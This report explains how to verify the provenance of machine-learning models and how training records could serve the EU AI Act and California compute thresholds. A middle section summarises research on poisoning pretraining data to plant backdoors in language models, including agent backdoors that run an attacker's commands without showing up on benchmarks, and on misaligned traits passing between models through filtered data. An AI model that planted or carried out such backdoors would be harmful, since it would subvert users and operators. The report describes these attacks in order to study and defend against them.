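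The verifier must also connect the proof to the model that people use. Most of these systems prove a calculation in fixed-point arithmetic, while companies normally train and release models in floating point. A proof of a separate fixed-point run on the same data isn't evidence about a model trained in floating point, because rounding differences would give the two runs different weights. The company has to release the weights from the proved run, or a copy that anyone can derive from them by a fixed conversion.

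If the weights are public, a verifier can repeat the conversion and recompute the commitment. The verifier needs to know the commitment's exact format, because a polynomial commitment is different from the SHA-256 digest in an in-toto statement. If users can reach the model only through an online service, they can't recompute the commitment, and the provider would have to prove separately that each answer came from the committed weights.

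## Checking an attested checkpoint and what a pass proves

Signed statements, hardware reports and proofs of training are useful only if someone checks them before using the model. Suppose a bank wants to run the support assistant on its own servers. It downloads the release with manifest digest e19a and the signed provenance statement, and has to decide whether to accept them.

### The verifier's procedure

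The bank's procedure combines steps that SLSA and CoSAI recommend with a check of the transparency log:

1. Recompute the digests. The bank hashes all six files, compares the results with the manifest, and compares the manifest's own digest with the subject of the statement. At 1 GB per second, the 16 GB of weights take about 16 seconds.
2. Check the signature and the signer. The certificate must name the company's signing service, and the bank must accept that service as a signer for the platform in the statement.
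3. Check the log entry. The Merkle proof must lead to a root that the log has published, and the timestamp must fall within the few minutes when the certificate was valid.
4. Compare the builder, code, settings and inputs with expectations that the bank wrote down beforehand.
5. Follow the links to earlier records as far as the bank's policy requires.
6. Record the decision and the reasons for it.

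The bank should finish these checks before loading the model, because some file formats can run code as they load, whereas hashing a file only reads its bytes. CoSAI advises repeating the check immediately before the software loads the files into memory, since someone could alter them after the download.

For the second step, each verifier keeps a list of the builders it trusts, with the signing identity and the highest build level it accepts for each. The verifier decides that level itself, so a platform that advertises Build L3 may appear on the bank's list at only L2.

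The fourth step depends on where the expectations come from. SLSA lets a verifier accept the first release and investigate any differences in later ones, but this gives no protection if the first release is bad. The bank could instead take the expected values from the company, through a channel that no single attacker can change, or from the source repository. For training data, the company has to publish the expected digest before the run. If the bank copied the expected digest from the provenance statement, the two would always match.

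SLSA does not require a particular depth for the fifth step. It notes that some limit is almost always necessary, because every chain eventually reaches something without provenance, such as the compiler that compiled the compiler.

For the last step, *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes a receipt that lists the artifact's digest, the policy version, the evidence accepted and rejected, and any approvals or exceptions. Each exception covers one exact case and expires. Koch also proposes that the software check the authorization again just before deployment, because the model or policy may have changed since the approval.

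### A pass and a failure

The bank writes its expectations in October, using values the company has published. The first release of the support assistant meets all of them. The next release has the manifest digest f402.

| Check | Expectation | First release | Next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Match the signed manifest | Match | Match |
| Signer | The company's signing service | Match | Match |
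| Log | Entry made while the certificate was valid | Found | Found |
| Builder | The isolated queue | Match | Match |
| Code | A reviewed commit on the main branch | 93fa | 93fa |
| Base model | 40c7 | 40c7 | 40c7 |
| Conversations | b81e | b81e | 6d2f |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.00005 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Seed | Any | 48213 | 70956 |
| Decision | | Accept | Reject |

The first release passes with one gap. The base model's publisher signed the model files but released no training record, so the chain ends at 40c7. The bank's policy lists 40c7 as an approved base model, and the bank notes the gap in its receipt.

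The next release fails even though its signature is valid. The bank can't tell from the digest 6d2f what went wrong, so it asks the company. The company finds that the job read version 3 of the conversations, which includes customers who have withdrawn their consent. It should retrain the model on version 4. If the bank instead added 6d2f to its accepted values, the release would pass even though it was trained on version 3.

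### Verification summaries and admission gates

If the bank runs the model on 200 servers, the servers do not all have to repeat the procedure. The bank's security team can sign a verification summary that lists the model's digest, the location from which servers should fetch the model, the policy, the time and the result. Each server then checks the signature, the digest, the location and the result, and confirms that the signer is allowed to issue summaries for that team. Servers check the location because the team may have approved the files only for an internal test.

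A summary gives the model's level on SLSA's scales, which do not cover whether the training data matched a commitment. The format allows custom values, so the bank could define one for that check. The servers still have to trust the security team because, according to SLSA, a summary does not protect against a compromised verifier.

Tan and colleagues propose an admission gate that checks every model before a team trains, fine-tunes or deploys it. The gate enforces rules on file formats, verifies any signatures and provenance, and scans for malicious code. It then allows the model, blocks it, or quarantines it for human review, and records the decision. Quarantine is sensible because so many models lack signed provenance that blocking them all would leave teams with few to use.

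In their example, a team downloads a checkpoint from a public hub. The checkpoint has no identified signer, and its format allows code to run when the model loads. The gate quarantines it and lists what would resolve the problem, such as a signature or a safer format. If the organisation also loads the model in a sandbox and sees it try to contact an outside server, the gate can block the checkpoint.

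Tan and colleagues have not yet tested this design, but they plan to try it on a package attack, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and backdoored models. They will measure coverage, the share of attack steps that trigger at least one policy. They also plan to count false alarms, which are just as important because a gate that quarantined everything would have perfect coverage.

### What follows from a pass

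After a pass, the bank knows that the company's signing service made a particular statement by a particular time. According to that statement, job 7716 on the isolated queue produced these exact files from base model 40c7, conversations b81e and code 93fa. The bank can conclude that the statement is true only if it trusts the platform and its administrators.

Two attacks on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, show how much depends on that trust. SLSA (2026) describes how attackers placed malicious code in a cache used by the release process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The code took an identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious packages. Their provenance was valid and named the correct repository, workflow and branch or tag, so checking those fields against expected values would not have exposed them. Build L3 is meant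 to prevent both the cache tampering and the token theft, so a verifier needs good evidence that a platform meets L3 before trusting it at that level.

In June 2026, attackers used a Red Hat employee's account to publish at least 32 malicious packages. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that the packages' provenance was accurate, since Red Hat's pipeline had built them. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the attackers worked from short-lived branches and never touched the protected main branch. A verifier that accepted only builds from the main branch could have rejected these packages, so the bank has good reason to include the branch in its expectations.

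Even if the platform is trustworthy, the bank should not infer more than the platform could observe. In Koch's design, each source of evidence has a list of properties it can establish, and the software rejects any claim that goes beyond that list. For example, a program that runs tests cannot establish that a person approved a release. Similarly, a signing service can establish which files a training job read, but not that customers consented to their use or that the resulting model is accurate or safe. Koch developed the rule for engineering work by AI agents and has not shown that it improves results in production, but it seems right for training records too.

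### Poisoned data in an honest run

A model can be compromised even if everyone who signs its records is honest and competent. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). Half of the models had about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the others had about 10 or 40. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until it saw the trigger, then produce gibberish.

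The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

Suppose an attacker puts 250 such documents on public websites and a trainer's crawler collects them. The trainer freezes the corpus, publishes its Merkle root, trains on exactly that data and signs an accurate statement. Every digest matches, and the trainer could produce a valid inclusion proof for each poisoned document. A replay audit and a proof of training would also pass, because the run followed the declared procedure on the declared data. If 250 documents were still enough for a corpus of fifteen billion, far larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested, a reviewer would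 be looking for one poisoned document in every 60 million.

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is fairly harmless, and the researchers did not test whether it would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

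Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tested whether backdoors survive later training in models of up to four billion parameters. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. Backdoors that made the agents run an attacker's command survived. Standard capability benchmarks did not reveal them. The poisoned four-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. They poisoned a share of a fixed-size corpus, so their results do not show whether the number of documents needed for this kind of backdoor also stays constant as the corpus grows.

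### Clean data with unexpected effects

Even when the records are accurate and nobody has poisoned the data, a model's behaviour can be unpredictable. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything except numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

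They repeated the experiment with a teacher that gave harmful answers because they had fine-tuned it on insecure code. They removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666, but about 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were still misaligned, and some endorsed violence. The rate for comparison models was roughly a tenth of that.

A data manifest for such a run would correctly list a file of numbers, and someone who read every line would find nothing wrong. The manifest would be more informative if it also identified the teacher, because the effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same or closely matched base models. Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations may have to examine where models and data came from, as well as how models behave.

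Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found subliminal learning fragile. In the openly available models they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, and it usually faded when they changed the instructions given to the student model. It also depended on the adapter's rank. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers at rank 32 but only 10% at rank 512, close to the original 9%. They could not test OpenAI's models the same way because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

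This fragility makes the effect less alarming but no easier to predict from a provenance record. A good provenance statement would include the adapter's rank, but a reader would have to test the model to learn that rank 32 produced a strong liking for wolves.

### What provenance still contributes

Defenders of provenance can reply that it was never meant to replace testing, and that it makes problems easier to investigate. If the support assistant starts giving customers dangerous advice, the bank can use its checks to rule out the hub and anyone who might have altered the files after signing, and focus on the base model, the conversations, the training code and the platform.

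Provenance also helps investigators find other affected models. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite a Stanford University investigation that found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a widely used image dataset. If every model had a linked record, investigators could search for the dataset's digest and find each model trained on it and its descendants. In practice, the search would miss models without records and those trained on a filtered copy with a different digest.

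Test results also become more useful. CoSAI allows outside parties to sign their own claims about a model, so a laboratory could test e19a and sign the score together with that digest. The bank could then confirm that it was running the tested weights and not a later version. Signing the score does not improve the test, though, and a backdoored model would have scored well on the benchmarks that Hu and colleagues used.

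A signed false statement is hard to disown, though this only matters if someone discovers the lie. The risk of being caught deters a company with a reputation to lose, but does little to deter an anonymous account on a public hub.

The reply makes a convincing case for keeping records, but most of these benefits come after someone notices a problem. The bank still has to test the assistant and limit the damage it could do. Tan and colleagues recommend giving a deployed model only the permissions it needs, restricting its access to networks and files, and logging what it does. These measures help whether the problem comes from a lie, an attack or an honest mistake.

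### Which method would catch which liar

The table assumes that the verifier runs every check and compares the released files with the final state in each record. Proofs of training are not yet practical for large models, so their column describes what they could do if they were practical.

| Who interferes or lies | Signed statements | Hardware attestation | Replay audits | Proofs of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
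| Outside attacker who uploads a doctored model with a stolen login | Catch it if the verifier requires the platform's signature | Catches it | Catch it | Catch it |
| Storage hub that swaps the files | Catch it | Catches it | Catch it | Catch it |
| Cloud operator who tampers with the job | Miss it if the operator also controls the signing service | Catches tampering by software, but not key theft with a device on the memory bus | Catch it if the sample includes a false step | Catch it |
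| Insider who changes data or code during the run | Catch changes that the platform observes, but not tampering with root access | Catches it if the measured software hashes all inputs and allows no remote shell | Catch it if the sample includes a false step | Catch it |
| Trainer that signs a false record | Miss it, but make the lie attributable | Catches it on machines that someone else controls, but an owner can forge the reports | Catch frequent cheating, but usually miss a single false step | Catch false data, code or settings, but not false labels or sources |
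| Outsider who poisons the data or base model before the trainer commits to it | Miss it, but help to trace affected models later | Misses it | Miss it | Miss it |

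## Provenance records as evidence for regulators and compute thresholds

A bank can refuse a model whose history it doubts, but a regulator may have to establish a fact about the training itself, such as how much computation it used. The company that knows the answer may have a reason to understate it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break rules tied to such facts, but neither European nor American law yet requires anyone to prove them independently.

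### Laws that depend on facts about training

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The July 2026 amendments left that threshold unchanged, according to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against attackers.

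A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the notification gives the estimated computation to two significant figures and explains the method. Providers should make this estimate before the main training run begins, so a provenance record of the finished run could later confirm or contradict it.

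Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation of the computation, training time and data, and give it to regulators on request. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt, but must still publish a summary of the training content. The Commission's template includes descriptions of the main datasets and a list of the most heavily scraped web domains, but it doesn't include digests, so nobody could match a summary to a Merkle root.

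Companies can demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice. Signatories to its transparency chapter keep their documentation for ten years after a model's release and protect it from unintended alteration. The code does not specify a method, but signing the documents and logging their digests would be a sensible one. A technical standard might eventually specify a method, but according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. Only a harmonised standard gives companies that follow it a legal presumption of compliance.

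California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, but the law does not require them to report how much computation they used or to document their training data. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

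| Rule | Declaration | Retained documents | Independent proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification, above 10²⁵ | Estimated computation and method | Assumptions behind the estimate | Not required |
| EU documentation, for general-purpose models | Public summary of the training content | Technical documentation | Not required, but the Commission can evaluate the model |
| California SB 53, above 10²⁶ | Safety framework and model reports | Unredacted versions of redacted documents, for five years | Not required |

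None of these texts mentions provenance attestation. Aguirre and Millet objected in 2024 that documentation laws rely on trusting the provider's claims, and the objection still holds.

The Commission's enforcement powers include requesting information, evaluating models and recalling them from the market. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers took effect. The unit may soon have many models to evaluate. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the 10²⁵ threshold within months. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), recommends raising the threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators can concentrate on the most advanced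 models.

### Two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B

The Commission accepts two ways of estimating computation. The first uses the model's architecture:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass multiplies and adds once per parameter, and the backward pass takes about twice as much work, which makes six operations in all. The formula suits dense models. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters that process each token should count.

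The second method uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of GPUs, L the time in seconds, H each GPU's peak speed and U the share of that speed the job achieved.

Meta published enough figures to estimate the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B both from its size and training tokens and from its hardware use. Meta trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, used 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours and reported utilization of 38 to 43%. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in bf16.

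| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware, 38% utilization | 1.11 × 10¹¹ GPU-seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.38 | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware, 43% utilization | The same, × 0.43 | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware, 50% utilization | The same, × 0.50 | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |

With Meta's utilization figures, the hardware estimate is 10 to 25% higher than the architecture estimate. Some of the GPU-hours may have been lost to interruptions. Meta reported that useful training took up a little over 90% of one 54-day period. Assuming 40% utilization and deducting a tenth of the GPU-hours gives 4.0 × 10²⁵, which is 4% above the architecture estimate. Every figure in the table puts the model above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

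The last row uses the 50% utilization that the Commission assumes in its own worked examples, and shows how much depends on this one input. Providers' estimates should be accurate to within 30%, and the architecture estimate is just outside that margin around 5.5 × 10²⁵. The margin also matters near the threshold, because a company that reports 8.0 × 10²⁴ could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and still have made an acceptable estimate.

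Providers may choose either method. Erben and colleagues want regulators to require both, because a large discrepancy between the two estimates could expose a false declaration. This check is weaker than it seems, because engineers usually calculate utilization from the architecture formula. They multiply the operations per token by the tokens processed per second and divide by the peak speed. If a company halves the number of tokens it declares, its calculated utilization also halves, and the two estimates still agree. The regulator might notice that the resulting utilization is suspiciously low, for example 20%.

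Provenance records could make most of the other inputs harder to falsify.

| Input | Who could attest to it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The platform, from the signed model files | Which parameters each token uses |
| Tokens | The platform, from the batches in each segment's record | Whether steps discarded after a rollback count |
| GPU-hours | The job scheduler | Whether the scheduler saw every machine |
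| Peak speed | The GPU, whose signed report identifies its type | Which number format the job used |
| Utilization | Usually only the training script | The script could report anything |

A regulator who trusts only the GPU-hours and the type of chip can still calculate an upper limit on training compute by assuming 100% utilization. For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit is 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which is slightly above California's threshold, so the regulator cannot rule out that the run crossed it. A bf16 run of fewer than 28 million H100-hours could not have crossed the threshold. FP8 doubles the peak speed and lowers that figure to 14 million, so the record has to include the number format. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

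### Computation outside the final run

For the 10²⁵ presumption, providers have to count all the computation that contributed to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. The provenance statement for the final training run may therefore cover only part of the total.

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, including what the company discards | Generating publicly accessible synthetic data |
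| Training the models whose weights the company merges | Training the teacher model used for distillation |
| Training the model that supplied the starting weights | Training reward models |
| Fine-tuning | Evaluations and exploratory experiments |

Suppose a company trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic. To get them, the company had a 405-billion-parameter model write five trillion tokens and kept the best fifth. Generating text needs only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this took another 4.05 × 10²⁴ operations. The total is 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

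If the company counted only the tokens it kept, the total would be 7.1 × 10²⁴. A regulator would need the record of the generation job to find the error, because the four trillion discarded tokens never reached the final run and would not appear in its data manifest. Oddly, the exception for public data would apparently let the company bring the same model back under the threshold by publishing all the synthetic text.

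Merged models need linked records for a different reason. Suppose two teams fine-tune the same base model, which took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Each team adds 0.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and the company then averages the two models' weights. Counting the base once gives 7 × 10²⁴, but adding the two models' separate totals gives 1.3 × 10²⁵. The first total seems right because the base was trained only once, but a regulator can calculate it only if the records show that both models came from the same base.

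To save memory, training software often discards intermediate values and calculates them again during the backward pass. The Commission also excludes this repeated work, but a counter on the chip would include it, so even an accurate hardware measurement could exceed the legal total. The provider would then need evidence from the software to explain the difference.

The same accounting determines when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider. As a guide, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of the original model's training computation. The eight-billion-parameter support assistant is far below this threshold. If its 200,000 conversations averaged 1,000 tokens, two fine-tuning passes took about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training its base model on 15 trillion tokens would have taken 7.2 × 10²³, and a third of that is about 12,500 times the fine-tuning computation.

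If the company did not know the base model's total and could not estimate it, the limit would instead be fixed at a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. For the support assistant, the fixed limit would be about a seventh of the ordinary one. A missing training record upstream can leave later developers with a stricter limit.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, which fits well with one signed record per step. The rule works less well for a series of modifications. If five companies in turn each added 30% of the original model's training computation, apparently none would become a provider. Total computation would still have more than doubled, which only a linked chain of records would reveal.

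### Runs that nobody recorded

A company's claim to have stayed below a compute threshold covers everything its chips did. The company could produce a genuine, accurate record of a small run and leave out a larger one. Replay audits and proofs of training would not reveal the larger run, because the small run would pass them. The traffic-hashing device in Peigné and colleagues' design would not reveal it either if the company did the larger run on a cluster without one.

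A hidden training run could be hard to notice. At 40% utilization, 5,000 H100s perform 10²⁵ operations in about 59 days, and they fit in 625 ordinary eight-GPU servers.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find such runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a Google DeepMind language model. The design has three parts:

1. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
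2. The company keeps enough information about every training run to show how it produced those weights.
3. Governments track chips through the supply chain so that nobody can collect a large number of unregistered ones.

An inspector would select chips, read their logs and ask the company to account for each snapshot of model weights. Weights that match no declared run would be evidence of a hidden one. If a laboratory had 100,000 registered chips and used 5,000 of them secretly, inspecting 59 at random would give a 95% chance of including at least one of the 5,000. With only 500 secret chips, the inspector would need to inspect about 600 for the same chance, but the run would take more than a year and a half.

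Secrecy is one objection. To account for a snapshot, the company has to convince inspectors that certain data and code produced certain weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Shavit intended the system to keep them confidential, but that requires a proof of training or an isolated place to replay the steps, with the difficulties of those methods. The proposal would also be expensive, since manufacturers would have to change their firmware and inspectors would need physical access to chips around the world. Chip owners with physical access might also tamper with the logs.

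Chips outside the scheme are probably the hardest problem. Random inspection cannot select a chip that is missing from the register, whether someone smuggled it, bought it before registration began or runs it in a country that has not joined. Shavit's third part is therefore essential, and technical improvements to the first two cannot replace it.

Erben and colleagues looked for methods that regulators could adopt sooner. Cloud companies could estimate the size of a training run from the metadata they hold about customers' jobs. They could also verify the identity of anyone who rents large amounts of computing power, much as banks verify their customers to prevent money laundering. Regulators could keep a register of large clusters, protect employees who report hidden runs, and investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared computation.

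Each of these methods would miss some runs. Cloud records do not cover a laboratory that owns its data centres, and a strong benchmark score may come from a better algorithm rather than more compute. Erben and colleagues add that cloud companies may resist handing over data because of client confidentiality, and that the AI Act gives regulators no clear authority to demand it. They conclude that comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements. That seems right, although whistleblower protection could work well without chip tracking or access to model weights.

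A laboratory that wanted to show that it had no undeclared large training runs could account for all its computing time, not just its released models. If it owned 20,000 H100s, it would have about 175 million GPU-hours a year, and signed records of every job, test and repair should add up to that figure. But a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes only about seven million GPU-hours at 40% utilization, so a 4% gap in the records would be enough to hide one. Ordinary failures and idle time could easily leave a gap that large.

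### The record before a court or regulator

In a dispute, a court would want to know who could use the signing key. A signature from an outside platform carries more weight than one from a service the laboratory's own administrators control. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding software to their training platform to check every finished job's records for compliance with the AI Act. This software could find a missing dataset description but could not detect a run on another company's machines.

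Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, courts presume that a qualified electronic timestamp shows the correct time and that a qualified electronic seal correctly identifies a document's origin. "Qualified" means that the service comes from an officially supervised provider. A court cannot reject an ordinary signature or timestamp merely because it is not qualified, but the party presenting it would have to show that it was reliable. A laboratory that expects to rely on its records in Europe could add a qualified timestamp to each one at little expense.

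In American federal courts, a qualified person can certify in writing that an electronic process produces accurate results, or that a copy's hash matches the original's. A party can use this certification to authenticate a training log without calling a witness. The other side can still argue that the log was wrong when the company made it.

The evidence also has to remain verifiable long after a release. After ten years, the signing certificate will have expired and the company that ran the transparency log may have closed. The laboratory should therefore store the certificate, the timestamp, the inclusion proof, the log's signed root and the salts for any hidden fields with each record. Keeping selected checkpoints as well would let an auditor replay part of the run. For models released before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply. If information about the training data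 no longer exists, the Commission lets them disclose and justify the gap.

Penalties for false entries vary widely. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. A company with a turnover of €20 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company spending $100 million on a training run might find tolerable. California's ban on false statements covers statements about catastrophic risks and compliance with the company's own framework, but not about the amount of computation.

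The European penalty partly addresses the problem of unrecorded runs. The Commission could ask a laboratory for a signed list of every run above, say, 10²⁴ operations, with the GPU-hours for each. It could not verify that the list was complete, but deliberately omitting a run would be an offence in itself, and an employee who knew of the missing run would have a specific false document to report. So far, the Commission has relied mainly on informal discussions with companies, and it expects to use its formal powers when those prove insufficient, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.
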